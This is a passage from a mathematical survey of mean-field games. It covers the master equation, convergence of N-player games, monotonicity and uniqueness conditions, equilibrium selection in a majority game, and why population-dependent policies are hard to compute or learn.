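With common noise, the characteristics become random. The terminal reward depends on every shock up to time T, but an agent's value at time t cannot depend on shocks that have not happened. The backward equation therefore has another unknown, a correction that adjusts the value as each shock arrives. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that this correction can be computed from the master value function V as ∫ D_μV(t, x, μ, y) μ(dy), which is the sensitivity of an agent's value to a shift of the whole population.

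### The limit of N-player games

When N players can all observe one another, each player's equilibrium value depends on the positions of all N. The values therefore solve a large coupled system, which Cardaliaguet and colleagues call the Nash system. With d states, Cecchin and Pelino count N·dᴺ equations, or 2 × 10²¹ for 20 players and ten states. Symmetry reduces this number, because a player only needs to know how many others are in each state. Bayraktar and Cohen (2017), in *Analysis of a Finite State Many Player Game Using its Master Equation*, work with this smaller system, which still has about 69 million equations in the same example.

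The smaller system leads directly to the master equation. When another player jumps from y to z, the distribution that a player sees changes by (e_z − e_y)/(N − 1), so her value changes by about D_yzV/(N − 1). There are (N − 1)μ(y) players in state y, and each makes that jump at rate λ*_z(y). The factors of N − 1 cancel, leaving μ(y) λ*_z(y) D_yzV, the population term in the master equation.

This sketch was hard to turn into a theorem on continuous space because nobody had bounds on the players' values that held for all N. Cardaliaguet and colleagues started from the limit instead. They inserted the master value function, evaluated at each player's position and the distribution of the others, into the Nash system and found that it satisfied every equation up to an error of order 1/N. The errors could have added up across the N equations, but Cardaliaguet and colleagues used the symmetry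 between players to control the total.

For any positions x₁, …, x_N with overall distribution μᴺ, they proved that

(1/N) Σᵢ | vᵢ − V(t, xᵢ, μᴺ) | ≤ C/N,

where vᵢ is player i's value in the N-player game. The proof requires only a sufficiently smooth solution of the master equation. Monotonicity matters for showing that such a solution exists, but plays no further part in the convergence argument.

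Their bound on the players' paths is much weaker. The expected largest distance between a player's path in the N-player equilibrium and the corresponding mean-field path is at most of order N^(−1/(d+8)), where d is now the dimension of the space. In two dimensions, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many players, although the true distance may shrink faster.

For finite states, Bayraktar and Cohen and, independently, Cecchin and Pelino proved that the error in the values is of order 1/N. This is faster than the 1/√N bound of Yardim and colleagues, but that bound is on the gain from deviating. Chance fluctuations of size 1/√N do not count as errors in the values here, because V takes the actual distribution of the N players as its input. The players in the N-player equilibrium also observe each other, which the earlier theorems on state-only policies did not cover. The 1/N theorems leave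 the constant in the error unspecified, so one cannot use them to work out how many players are enough.

### A game with an explicit solution

*Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (2013) introduced a model of banks whose master equation one can solve by hand. Hu and Laurière (2023), in *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games*, use it to test numerical methods. A bank's state x is the logarithm of its reserves, m is the population mean, and the bank chooses a rate a at which to borrow or lend. In a simple version, its state follows dx = a dt + σ dB + σ₀ dW, where B is individual noise and W is common noise. Its running reward is

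−a²/2 + q a (m − x) − κ(m − x)²/2,

and its terminal reward is −c(m − x)²/2. The terms with a² and κ penalise large transactions and distance from the mean. The term with q encourages a bank to borrow when it is below the mean and to lend when it is above. The condition q² ≤ κ keeps the bank's problem concave.

Since the rewards are quadratic, try a quadratic solution:

V(t, x, μ) = −η(t)(m − x)²/2 − ζ(t).

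Its derivative in x is η(m − x), so the best action maximises −a²/2 + q a(m − x) + a η(m − x). This gives the master policy

a = (q + η(t))(m − x).

Two parts of the master equation now disappear. The average of m − x over the population is zero, so the banks' choices do not move the mean and the population term vanishes. A common shock moves x and m by the same amount and leaves m − x unchanged, so the common-noise term vanishes as well. Matching the coefficients of (m − x)² in what remains gives

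η' = (q + η)² − κ,  η(T) = c,

which is a Riccati equation, a differential equation that is quadratic in its unknown. The remaining terms give ζ' = −σ²η/2 with ζ(T) = 0, so ζ measures the expected loss from individual noise.

With q = 0, κ = 1 and no terminal reward, the solution is η(t) = tanh(T − t). With three units of time left, a bank closes its gap to the mean at a rate of 0.995 times the gap. This factor falls to 0.762 with one unit left and about 0.1 with 0.1 left, because less time remains to benefit from being closer. In the discounted game with an infinite horizon, η is constant and solves ρη + (q + η)² = κ. For q = 0, κ = 1 and a discount rate of ρ = 0.1, η is 0.951.

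Without common noise, the mean stays at its initial value m₀. With common noise, the mean at time t is m₀ + σ₀W(t), but the formula for the master policy is the same. After a shock that moves every bank's reserves, a state-only policy that used m₀ in place of m would keep pulling reserves towards the old average, which would leave every bank worse off.

The finite game is also solvable. *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) explains that its linear-quadratic structure gives explicit equilibria for every N, which converge to the mean-field equilibrium. For the same parameters, with no discounting and a long time left, the policy when banks observe one another is

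a = √((N − 1)/(N + 1)) (m − x).

The factor is 0.905 for ten banks, 0.990 for a hundred and 1 in the limit, so it falls short of the limit by about 1/N. A bank in a small population shifts the average slightly when it moves, so it has less reason to close the gap by itself.

In other linear-quadratic games, the agents' choices do move the mean. *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (Laurière, 2021) solves one for a fixed starting distribution by computing the mean forward in time and a coefficient of the agent's value backward. Alternating between the two calculations converged in one test but failed when a terminal weight rose from 1 to 2.45. Guided by the master equation, one can instead write the coefficient as a multiple ψ(t) of the current mean. Substituting this into Laurière's equations gives a single backward Riccati equation for ψ that does not depend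 on the starting distribution. As long as ψ stays finite over the whole horizon, solving that equation once gives the policy for every starting mean.

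## Checking that a master policy exists

When a game has no explicit solution like the bank model's, it helps to know whether a master policy exists before training a network to find one. Perrin and colleagues prove that a discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a master policy if an equilibrium exists from every starting distribution and the equilibrium flow from each is unique.

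### Joining the equilibria into one policy

For each distribution μ, take an equilibrium policy for a population that starts there, and write πₙ^μ(a | x) for what it prescribes at time n. The proof keeps only the opening step of each one:

π̃(a | x, μ) = π₀^μ(a | x).

An agent who uses π̃ acts at every step as if the game had just begun. We need to show that this still produces an equilibrium.

Let μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … be the equilibrium flow from μ₀. At time 0, π̃ agrees with the equilibrium policy from μ₀, so the population moves to μ₁. At time 1, π̃ uses the first step of the equilibrium policy from μ₁, while the original policy uses its second step. The rest of the original equilibrium is also an equilibrium from μ₁, because the discounted game is the same from every step onward. Only one equilibrium flow starts from μ₁, so both policies take the population to μ₂. Repeating the argument shows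 that π̃ reproduces the whole flow.

The two policies may still prescribe different actions where agents are indifferent, but this doesn't matter because the actions that π̃ uses along the flow are all best responses to the same future.

Uniqueness also makes the master value function continuous in μ if p and r vary continuously with the mean field. Under that condition, a limit of equilibria is also an equilibrium. When only one equilibrium flow starts from each μ, the flow therefore changes continuously with μ, and so does the value. The policy need not be continuous, because ties between actions can allow more than one choice of policy.

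### The monotonicity condition

Continuity of p and r does not make the equilibrium unique. The usual extra condition is Lasry-Lions monotonicity. Suppose that the reward splits into r_A(x, a) + r_M(x, μ), so that the population affects only the second part. The game is monotone if, for any two different distributions μ and μ',

Σₓ (μ(x) − μ'(x)) (r_M(x, μ) − r_M(x, μ')) < 0.

The condition means that states tend to become less rewarding as they gain people. Perrin and colleagues use the crowd-averse reward −log μ(x) in their test games. Each term of the sum is then (μ(x) − μ'(x))(log μ'(x) − log μ(x)), which is negative wherever the two distributions differ. For the distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), the sum is −0.416. The crowd-seeking reward μ(x) fails the condition because its sum is Σₓ (μ(x) − μ'(x))², which is 0.18 for the same pair.

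The term −log μ(x) grows without limit as a cell empties, so existence theorems for continuous rewards do not cover it directly. Replacing it with −log(μ(x) + ε), for a small positive ε, removes the problem and still satisfies the inequality.

To see why monotonicity gives uniqueness, suppose that transitions do not depend on the population and that two equilibria start from μ₀, one with policy π and flow μ, the other with π' and μ'. Neither policy can do better than the other against its rival's own flow:

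J(μ₀, π; μ) ≥ J(μ₀, π'; μ) and J(μ₀, π'; μ') ≥ J(μ₀, π; μ').

An agent who uses π has state distribution μₙ at time n whatever everyone else does, and one who uses π' has μ'ₙ. When we add the inequalities, the r_A terms therefore cancel, which leaves

Σₙ γⁿ Σₓ (μₙ(x) − μ'ₙ(x)) (r_M(x, μₙ) − r_M(x, μ'ₙ)) ≥ 0.

Monotonicity makes the inner sum negative whenever μₙ and μ'ₙ differ, so the flows must be identical, which is the uniqueness the theorem requires. The argument covers neither the epidemic example, where the infected share changes the transitions, nor rewards that multiply an action by a function of the population.

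### Displacement monotonicity

Some games have a unique equilibrium even though they violate the monotonicity condition. One example is the bank model, which has a smooth master value function and a unique equilibrium from every starting distribution. The model penalises distance from the mean by κ(m − x)²/2. For two distributions with means m and m', the sum in the monotonicity condition equals κ(m − m')², which is positive whenever the means differ, so the condition fails.

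Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, study a different condition, which suits continuous space. Pair each person in one crowd with a person in another, and let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the positions of a random pair. A reward F(x, μ) is displacement monotone if, for every way of pairing any two crowds μ₁ and μ₂,

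E[ (∇ₓF(ξ₁, μ₁) − ∇ₓF(ξ₂, μ₂)) · (ξ₁ − ξ₂) ] ≤ 0.

The bank penalty satisfies the condition because the left side equals −κ times the variance of ξ₁ − ξ₂. More generally, the condition holds when agents are attracted to one another through any penalty that is a symmetric, convex function of the distance between them.

Neither Lasry-Lions monotonicity nor displacement monotonicity implies the other. Displacement monotonicity requires F to be concave in the agent's own position, so a reward U(x) + W(μ) with a non-concave U is not displacement monotone. The same reward satisfies the weak form of Lasry-Lions monotonicity, with ≤ in place of <, because W(μ) does not depend on x. Conversely, subtracting a large enough multiple of |x|² from any reward with bounded second derivatives makes it displacement monotone but does not change the Lasry-Lions sum.

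Under displacement monotonicity and further smoothness conditions, Gangbo and colleagues prove that the master equation has a unique smooth solution over any finite horizon, with or without common noise. The rewards need not split into an action part and a population part. The main step is to show that the value function inherits displacement monotonicity from the terminal reward, which bounds how fast the value can change with μ. The theorem requires bounded derivatives, so it does not cover the quadratic bank penalty, which serves only to illustrate displacement monotonicity.

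*Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games* (2026) extends this kind of result to games in which agents also respond to the distribution of one another's actions. Its uniqueness proof starts from a smooth solution, shows that the solution generates an equilibrium, and uses the uniqueness of equilibria.

### A game with three equilibria

*On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* studies a two-state game in which agents want to join the majority. The states are 1 and −1, and s is the share of the population in state 1 minus the share in state −1. Agents choose the rate a at which they jump and incur a penalty of a²/2 per unit of time. At time T, they receive s if they are in state 1 and −s if they are in state −1. The monotonicity sum for this terminal reward is (s − s')², which has the wrong sign.

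If the population starts at s₀, its final value S must solve

T²S³ + T(2 − T)S|S| + (1 − 2T)S = s₀.

This has one solution for every s₀ when T is at most 1/2, and three when T is above 2. For T in between, the number of solutions depends on s₀. With T = 1, for example, there are three equilibria when |s₀| is below 5/27, or about 0.185. If s₀ = 0.1, so that 55% of the population starts in state 1, the possible final values are 0.682, −0.115 and −0.530, which put 84%, 44% and 24% of the population in state 1. Each outcome is self-fulfilling, because agents who expect a majority to form have a reason to join it.

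The same change appears in the master equation. Let w(τ, s) be the advantage of being in state 1 with τ units of time left. It satisfies

∂w/∂τ + ∂/∂s ( s w|w|/2 − w²/2 ) = 0,  w(0, s) = 2s.

This is a conservation law, the type of equation that also describes shock waves. Near an even split, w is approximately 2s/(1 − 2τ), so its slope there is 2 at the end of the game, 10 with 0.4 units of time left, and infinite with 0.5 left. No smooth solution exists for longer horizons. Several discontinuous functions solve the equation in a weaker sense, but only one is the entropy solution, which satisfies an extra condition on how the value may jump. It corresponds to the equilibrium in which the initial majority keeps its lead. With one unit of time left, w jumps from −0.764 just below an even split to 0.764 just above it, so agents leave state 1 on one side of the split and state −1 on the other.

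A master policy still exists in this game, so uniqueness is sufficient but not necessary. Agents can always follow the equilibrium that preserves the current majority, and at an exact tie they can settle on either side. Arbitrary choices of equilibrium would not work. If a rule picked the equilibrium ending at −0.530 when s is 0.1, but one that preserves the majority when s is 0.05, the population would head towards state −1, reach s = 0.05 and turn back, following neither equilibrium.

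In discrete time, a jump can also stop the backward computation. In the two-round location game, agents left L until its share reached 0.55, where staying and leaving had equal value. If the next step's value jumped at that share, agents could switch from preferring to leave to preferring to stay without being indifferent at any share, and the step would have no equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium do finite populations reach?

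With N players who observe one another, the majority game has only one symmetric equilibrium. In it, nobody leaves the majority, so the population cannot cross an even split. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* uses this fact to prove that the players' values converge to the entropy solution. At any fixed distance from an even split, the error is at most of order 1/N, but the constant in this bound grows without limit as that distance shrinks. For populations that start exactly at the split, the evidence comes from simulations, in which each side wins half the time.

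In this potential game, the selected equilibrium also maximises the planner's objective, but this does not hold in general. The paper cites a linear-quadratic game, studied by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, in which the equilibria selected by the finite game do not give a representative player the best outcome. Each of the three equilibria here, including those not selected, is still an approximate equilibrium for large N if players use the corresponding state-only policies.

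*A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (Graber, 2025) describes the choice of a selection principle as a modelling decision. Graber adds a little noise to a class of games in which one number determines the equilibrium, and bounds the distance to the entropy solution as the noise vanishes. The idea resembles Reinhard Selten's requirement that an equilibrium survive small mistakes by the players.

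Graber also shows that the finite game can have several equilibria even when the infinite game has only one. In a version of his example, N players start at 0 and each chooses a final position y at a cost of y²/2 + σy, where σ is the average of z|z| over the other players' final positions z. In the infinite game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay at 0. With ten players, staying at 0 is still an equilibrium, but so is a split in which five players go to 9 and five to −9. A player at −9 sees five others at 9 and four at −9, so her σ is (5 × 81 − 4 × 81)/9 = 9, which makes −9 her best choice. For larger even N, the two groups go to N − 1 and −(N − 1), so the split does not approach the mean-field equilibrium as N grows.

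### How common noise can restore uniqueness

In the majority game, a small difference at the start decides the outcome. Random shocks to the whole population can weaken this dependence, because a population just above an even split may soon fall below it. The value on each side of the split then averages over both outcomes, which smooths the jump in value at the split.

*Finite state Mean Field Games with Wright-Fisher common noise* (Bayraktar, Cecchin and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a theorem for any finite number of states. Wright-Fisher noise comes from population genetics, where it describes random changes in the frequency of a gene. It weakens as a state empties, so shares never become negative. The noise adds second derivatives in μ to the master equation, and these have the same smoothing effect as heat diffusion.

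Because the smoothing fades at the edge of the simplex, Bayraktar and colleagues also let agents jump without penalty into nearly empty states. If the rewards are smooth enough and these jumps are frequent enough, the master equation has a unique smooth solution for any positive noise level, even without monotonicity. The equilibrium is then unique whenever no state is empty at the start. *Finite state mean field games with Wright Fisher common noise as limits* (2020) obtains the same game as a limit of N-player games in which each player has a weight as well as a state.

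The theorem does not cover every common shock. On continuous space, Delarue used infinite-dimensional noise to force uniqueness. A finite-dimensional shock was enough in a linear-quadratic game, where the mean and variance describe the whole equilibrium distribution. Adding noise to an application that has none also changes the game. If the noise is weak, the solution may be smooth but very steep.

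### Weak solutions

A master value function can also be continuous but have kinks, like the clipped function c(m) in the two-location game. It is not differentiable at the kinks, so it cannot satisfy the master equation there in the ordinary sense. For games with finitely many states, *Monotone solutions for mean field games master equations* (Bertucci, 2020) gives a definition of a solution that requires continuity but not differentiability.

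Write V(μ) for the vector of values in all states. For a fixed vector v and distribution ν, consider a point μ* at which ⟨V(μ) − v, μ − ν⟩ is largest. If V is smooth and μ* is an interior point, the derivative of this expression is zero, so

DV(μ*)ᵀ(μ* − ν) = v − V(μ*).

The right side contains no derivatives. Bertucci multiplies the master equation by μ* − ν, substitutes the right side into it, and requires the resulting inequality to hold at every such strict maximum. In monotone games, at most one continuous function satisfies this condition. If solutions of approximate games converge uniformly, their limit solves the limiting game. Bertucci uses the definition for games in which agents can quit at any time. In these games, the population can change abruptly even though the value remains continuous.

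*Monotone solutions to mean field games master equation in the L2-monotone setting* (2025) extends this approach to displacement monotone games and proves that solutions exist for some rewards that vary too sharply with the population for earlier results to apply. *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls* (2026) connects several competing definitions of a solution. It shows, for example, that every weak solution, as the paper defines it, is also a monotone solution of the Lasry-Lions type. These definitions rely on monotonicity, so they do not cover the jump in the majority game. Entropy solutions cover that jump, and Graber notes that Cecchin and Delarue have extended them to potential games.

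### What to check before fitting a policy

1. Check that p and r are continuous in the mean field. Thresholds, such as a bar that suddenly loses its appeal when 10% of the population is there, need separate treatment.
2. See whether transitions ignore the population and whether the reward splits into an action part and a population part. If so, test the monotonicity inequality. When r_M(x, μ) = Σ_y K(x, y)μ(y), the test is an eigenvalue calculation: K + Kᵀ must be negative definite on vectors whose entries sum to zero. For other rewards, random pairs of distributions can reveal a violation but cannot prove that there is none.
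3. If the inequality fails, look for another route to uniqueness, such as displacement monotonicity, a short horizon or, in a potential game, a strictly concave planner's problem.
4. If none applies, solve the game several times from the same μ₀ with different initial guesses. Two different equilibrium flows settle the question, whereas repeated agreement is only weak evidence of uniqueness.
5. If there are several equilibria, choose a selection rule before generating training data, and apply it to every start.

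The last step matters because a network trained on a mixture of equilibria learns their average. In the majority game with T = 1 and s₀ = 0.1, the initial advantage of state 1 is 0.811 in the equilibrium that preserves the majority and −0.693 in the one that ends at −0.530. If the training data contain both equally often, a least-squares fit gives 0.059, which is not the initial advantage in any of the three equilibria.

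Even with consistent data, a continuous function cannot reproduce a jump. Somewhere near the even split, its error must be at least half the jump, which is 0.764 here, however large the network. Cohen and colleagues guarantee a small maximum error for their neural networks, but only when the master equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. The average error can be small even when there is a jump. If the fit replaces the jump with a straight line between s = −0.01 and s = 0.01 and is exact elsewhere, its mean squared error over all s is only about 0.002.

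A small error in the location of the jump can reverse the outcome. If the fitted advantage changes sign at s = 0.02 instead of 0, a population that starts at 0.01 ends with about four fifths of its members in state −1 instead of state 1. Exploitability may barely increase, because the population then follows a path close to another equilibrium. Detecting the error requires running the policy from populations on both sides of the suspected jump and comparing the resulting flows with equilibria computed separately under the chosen selection rule.

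## Why the policy is hard to approximate

A population-dependent policy is much harder to compute than a state-only one, even if the game has a unique equilibrium from every initial distribution and a smooth master value function. The mean field adds many inputs, and the policy being learned determines which values those inputs take.

### Too many distributions to list

A state-only policy is a finite table of action probabilities. A population-dependent policy has such a table for every population distribution, and with d states these distributions form a simplex of d − 1 dimensions. One could store tables at a grid of distributions and interpolate between them. If each state's share of the population is a multiple of one tenth, the grid has (d + 9)! / (10! (d − 1)!) points, which is the number of ways to divide ten equal groups of people among d states.

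| States | Grid points with shares in tenths | Factor by which evaluations must grow to halve the worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 4 |
| 11 | 184,756 | 1,024 |
| 32 | about 1.1 billion | about 2.1 billion |
| 256 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ |

Even this grid is too coarse for a game with many states. A crowd spread evenly over 256 cells has about 0.4% of its members in each, but every grid point has people in at most ten cells. To match the nearest grid point, 96% of the evenly spread crowd would have to move. Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit of traditional methods such as finite differences at about three states.

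The last column comes from approximation theory. Suppose an algorithm evaluates an unknown function at k distributions and has no other information except that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the distance between two distributions. Let r be the largest distance from any distribution to the nearest of these k. A function that is zero except for a cone of height Lr around the farthest distribution has the same k values as a function that is zero everywhere. The algorithm returns the same answer for both, so its error is at least Lr/2 for one of them. Since k balls of radius r must cover a space of d − 1 dimensions, r shrinks no faster than k^(−1/(d−1)). Halving the worst-case error therefore takes about 2^(d−1) times as many evaluations.

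The same limit applies to a neural network, because it also learns from a finite number of evaluations. But the argument is about the worst-case Lipschitz function, and the policy of a particular game may be much simpler.

### The policy changes its own targets

To improve a policy, an algorithm estimates the value of each action and shifts probability towards the better ones. In a game, these values depend on what everyone else does next. In the two-round location game with 90% of the population at L, leaving was better if nobody else left, and staying was better if everyone else left, even though the agent's state and the current mean field were the same in both cases.

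*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* proves a general version of this point. Two population policies can agree on everything that affects the current reward and transitions but give the same action different values, because they lead to different populations later. The proposition is about state-only policies, but it also applies to population-dependent ones, since a state-only policy is a population-dependent policy that ignores the mean field.

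Each update of the policy changes the values that the network is supposed to fit. It also makes part of the old data obsolete. A recorded step contains a state, an action, a mean field, a reward, a next state and a next mean field. The reward and the next state are still valid samples after the policy changes, because the reward function r and the transition probabilities p have not changed. The next mean field is no longer valid, because the old policy produced it. An algorithm that reuses old steps has to recompute this entry or accept an error in its targets.

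### A higher reward is not always progress

In a single-agent problem, the reward of any policy is a lower bound on the optimum, so a policy with a higher reward is better. The comparison principle gives similar bounds for approximate solutions of the Bellman equation. A function that satisfies the equation with an inequality in one direction lies above the true value, and one that satisfies the opposite inequality lies below it, so a numerical method can bound the solution between two such functions. The master equation does not allow such bounds, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to its solution coming from a fixed point of best responses.

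For the same reason, a high average reward doesn't show that a policy is close to equilibrium. In the one-round location game with 90% of the population starting at L, the policy with the highest average reward leaves 55% there, whereas the equilibrium leaves 60%. Its exploitability is 0.035, because the 35% of agents who move could each gain 0.1 by staying. Training the shared policy to maximise average reward would therefore move it away from the equilibrium.

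An algorithm can safely maximise one agent's reward while holding the population's behaviour fixed. But it then has to update that behaviour, which changes the problem it has just solved.

### Training visits few distributions

Without common noise, running a policy from one initial distribution produces one distribution per time step. Running it from 100 initial distributions for 50 steps therefore produces at most 5,000 distributions, while the grid for 11 states has 184,756 points.

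The trajectories can also bunch together. In the two-round location game, equilibrium play takes every starting share at L above 0.55 to exactly 0.55 after one round. A network trained for the second round only on equilibrium flows would therefore have no training data for a crowd with 90% at L. Its output would still need to be right for that crowd, which could arise if something disturbed the population or if a partly trained first-round policy left too many people at L.

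Common noise spreads the trajectories over more of the simplex but makes each policy harder to evaluate. As Wibault and colleagues explain, evaluating a policy exactly would require averaging over every mean field the shocks could produce, which is intractable. Estimates based entirely on sampled play avoid that calculation but have high variance.

Perrin and colleagues consider it infeasible to train on every possible distribution, so they choose a finite set of initial distributions. A neural network uses the same weights for all distributions, so an update that improves its output for one can worsen its output for another. The order of training therefore matters, because if the algorithm finishes with one initial distribution before turning to the next, the new data won't correct errors introduced for the earlier one. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting.

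In an extreme case, a network that trains last on m = 0.9 in the one-round location game could give the answer for 0.9 at every m. It would then be no better than the state-only policy computed for that start, which sends people towards the congestion when the crowd is at R. To avoid this kind of forgetting, Perrin and colleagues use every training start in each iteration.

Coverage is even harder to achieve when the learner has only recorded data and no simulator. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* points out that such data contain rewards and transitions only along the population flows of the policies that generated them. A new policy produces another flow, and an agent who deviates from that policy may visit states that its followers rarely reach. The paper proves a bound on exploitability if the data cover the candidate policy and a nearly best response to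 it, even if they don't cover every possible deviation. The bound applies to state-only policies and one starting distribution. A master policy would need similar coverage from every starting distribution.

### How small errors grow

*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* shows how errors in a population-dependent policy affect its exploitability. Let H be the number of time steps and R the largest absolute reward in one step. The constants L_r, L_P and L_E bound how strongly the reward, the transitions and the policy respond to the mean field. For example, if the mean field moves by a distance of 0.1, the policy's action probabilities change by at most 0.1 L_E.

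The paper compares the learned policy with an exact equilibrium policy in two ways:

- The action error δ_A is the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, measured in the states and mean fields that the equilibrium population visits.
- The distribution error δ_D is the average distance between the state-action distributions of two populations, one following each policy under the same shocks.

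Both errors refer to the time step at which the average is largest. The exploitability E of the learned policy satisfies

E ≤ δ_A [ R H² + 2(L_r + R(1 + L_E)) (1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ / (L_P + L_E)² ]

and

E ≤ δ_D [ H(2L_r + R + 3R L_E) + 3R H²(L_P + L_E) ].

The bound based on action errors grows exponentially with the horizon, while the one based on distribution errors grows only polynomially. To see where the exponential comes from, let Dₙ be the expected distance between the two populations at time n. The proof shows that

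Dₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L_P + L_E) Dₙ + δ_A.

The gap at time n, Dₙ, carries over to the next step. It can grow by L_P Dₙ because the transitions depend on the mean field, and by L_E Dₙ because the agents' actions also depend on it. The last term is the new error that the learned policy makes even when given the right distribution.

For a state-only policy, L_E is zero. Under a population-dependent policy, if earlier errors have shifted the population distribution slightly, agents choose different actions in response, which may shift it further.

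If H = 20, R = L_r = 1, L_P = 0 and L_E = 0.5, the exploitability is at most about 66,900 δ_A, or 690 δ_D. Guaranteeing a value below 1 would require an action error below about 0.000015, or a distribution error below about 0.0014.

In the polynomial bound, δ_D already includes the accumulation of errors, so a policy with small action errors can still have a large distribution error. To make δ_D small, an algorithm has to run the learned policy on a whole population and correct the resulting distributions, not just copy the right actions along the equilibrium flow.

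Imitation is easier for a single agent among experts, because the population does not respond to her mistakes. The paper proves that her expected reward differs from an expert's by at most R H² δ_A, which is 400 δ_A in the example.

These results cover population-dependent policies and common noise, but only from one fixed start. The exploitability counts only deviations that satisfy the same limit L_E. L_E must also be finite, which rules out policies that jump, such as the one in the majority game.

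The bounds can be far too pessimistic, because a policy's reaction to the population can also correct errors. In the one-round location game, the probability of leaving L rises about 1.67 times as fast as m when m is just above 0.6. The transitions do not depend on the population, so the recursion allows a gap to grow by a factor of 2.67 in one step. But populations that start at 0.7 and 0.8 both move to 0.6, so the gap between them disappears.

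### Which problems are computationally hard

Finding an equilibrium from even one start can be hard when the model is fully known. Yardim and colleagues prove that three problems are PPAD-complete, which makes them as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time. All three involve state-only policies:

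1. Given a policy, find a distribution that one step of the population update leaves almost unchanged. This is hard when transitions can depend on the population through arithmetic, maxima and minima, even though no agent is optimising anything.
2. Given a starting distribution, find an approximate equilibrium of a game with two time steps. This is hard even if the transitions ignore the population, when rewards can depend on it through the same operations.
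3. Solve the same two-step problem when the rewards are linear in the population shares.

The stationary-distribution problem and the two-step problem with general rewards are hard for some fixed ε when the permitted error is ε divided by the number of states. For linear rewards, the proof treats the required accuracy as part of the input, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states and 1/ε.

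The proof for linear rewards encodes a two-player game as a population game. Half the agents start as one player and half as the other. In the first step, each agent chooses one of her player's strategies. In the second, she receives the expected payoff of that strategy against the mixture of strategies the other half chose. An equilibrium of the population game therefore gives an equilibrium of the two-player game.

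The theorems are not stated for population-dependent policies, but the two-step results also limit how easily one can compute a master policy. If a master policy is quick to evaluate, running it forward from the required start quickly gives a state-only equilibrium. An efficient method for finding such master policies in all these games would therefore also solve the hard problems.

These difficulties do not arise in every mean-field game. Yardim and colleagues note that finite-horizon games are tractable when rewards are monotone and transitions do not depend on the population, so a game that passes the previous section's monotonicity test may avoid the worst case.

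### How many samples does learning need?

When the transitions are unknown, a learner also has to collect data. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder...* (Huang, He and Krause, 2024) proves that the game itself need not greatly increase the amount of data needed. The learner knows the rewards and the starting distribution, and has a class M of candidate transition models that includes the true one. It can choose one policy for the population and another for a single agent, then observe that agent's trajectory.

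Ignoring logarithmic factors other than those in the size of M, the learner finds a policy with exploitability at most ε, with high probability, after a number of trajectories of order

H⁷ (1 + L_r H)² K (log |M|)³ / ε².

K measures how hard the candidate models are to tell apart once the population's policy is fixed. With finite states and actions, K is at most the number of state-action pairs. The theorem assumes that transitions and rewards are Lipschitz in the mean field, but requires neither monotonicity nor a contraction.

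Fixing a reference policy for the population reduces how much the learner has to learn, because each candidate model then predicts one population flow and becomes an ordinary single-agent model along it. The learner collects trajectories and discards the models that predict them badly. If a policy is an equilibrium in one model, and a second model nearly agrees with the first along the flow that policy produces, then the policy is also nearly an equilibrium in the second. The learner can therefore find an equilibrium without knowing how the population would behave across the whole simplex. Huang and colleagues choose the reference policies so that each round either finds an approximate equilibrium or eliminates at least half of the remaining models.

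A fixed point is easier to learn than a cooperative optimum in terms of the number of samples required. To maximise their total reward, cooperating agents may have to find one good distribution that could be anywhere in the simplex. Huang and colleagues construct a cooperative problem in which the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states.

The result does not cover population-dependent policies, and the shortcut does not extend to a master policy. Data from near one equilibrium flow are enough for one initial distribution, but a master policy has to be an equilibrium from every initial distribution. The bound also applies to the number of samples, not computing time, so it does not contradict the hardness results.

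Part of the difficulty remains in log |M|. Huang and colleagues note that it can grow exponentially with the size of the game if M has to represent every Lipschitz dependence on the mean field. For models with a fixed number of parameters, such as a given neural network, it grows roughly in proportion to that number, but the theorem still assumes that one of those models is correct.

*Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2024) avoids fitting a model of the population because learning functions on the space of distributions can be impractical. Its method learns from play among N agents that need not be identical. For certain monotone games, it needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories to reach exploitability ε, apart from an error due to the finite population and the differences between agents. This guarantee, too, is for state-only policies.

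### What makes some games easier

Smoothness reduces the number of distributions that an algorithm has to evaluate. If a function's first derivatives are also Lipschitz, the best worst-case error shrinks like k^(−2/(d−1)) instead of k^(−1/(d−1)). With 11 states, halving the error then takes 32 times as many evaluations instead of 1,024 times as many. Cohen and colleagues warn that the master value function need not be twice differentiable, so one cannot assume much more smoothness than this. Their neural networks nevertheless handled test problems of dimension up to 15.

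Many games also depend on the population through only a few numbers. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* gives the example of a routing game with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes per pair. A full description of the population needs the share of players on each of the 400 pair-route combinations, but delays depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments. With the same network size and training budget, a method that learned a compact summary of the population predicted rewards better and produced state-only policies closer to equilibrium than methods that did not fully use this structure.

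That routing game lasts only one step. In longer games, the numbers that determine the current reward may not be enough to choose an action. Yardim and He point out that standard crowd and beach-bar games are sparse, meaning each agent is affected only by the share of the population at her own state. But a pedestrian's best route also depends on how crowded the cells ahead will be when she reaches them, and therefore on where everyone else is now.

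A master policy can use a summary of the population instead of the full distribution if the summary determines the relevant rewards and transitions and its own next value under that policy. The population mean meets this condition in the bank model, because each bank's best action depends only on its distance from the mean and the mean's future does not depend on the rest of the distribution. Traffic counts on a few bridges usually do not meet it, because two cities can have the same counts now while a long queue approaches one of the bridges in only one city. A driver who sees only the current counts cannot tell which bridge to avoid.

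## Choosing how the policy receives the population distribution

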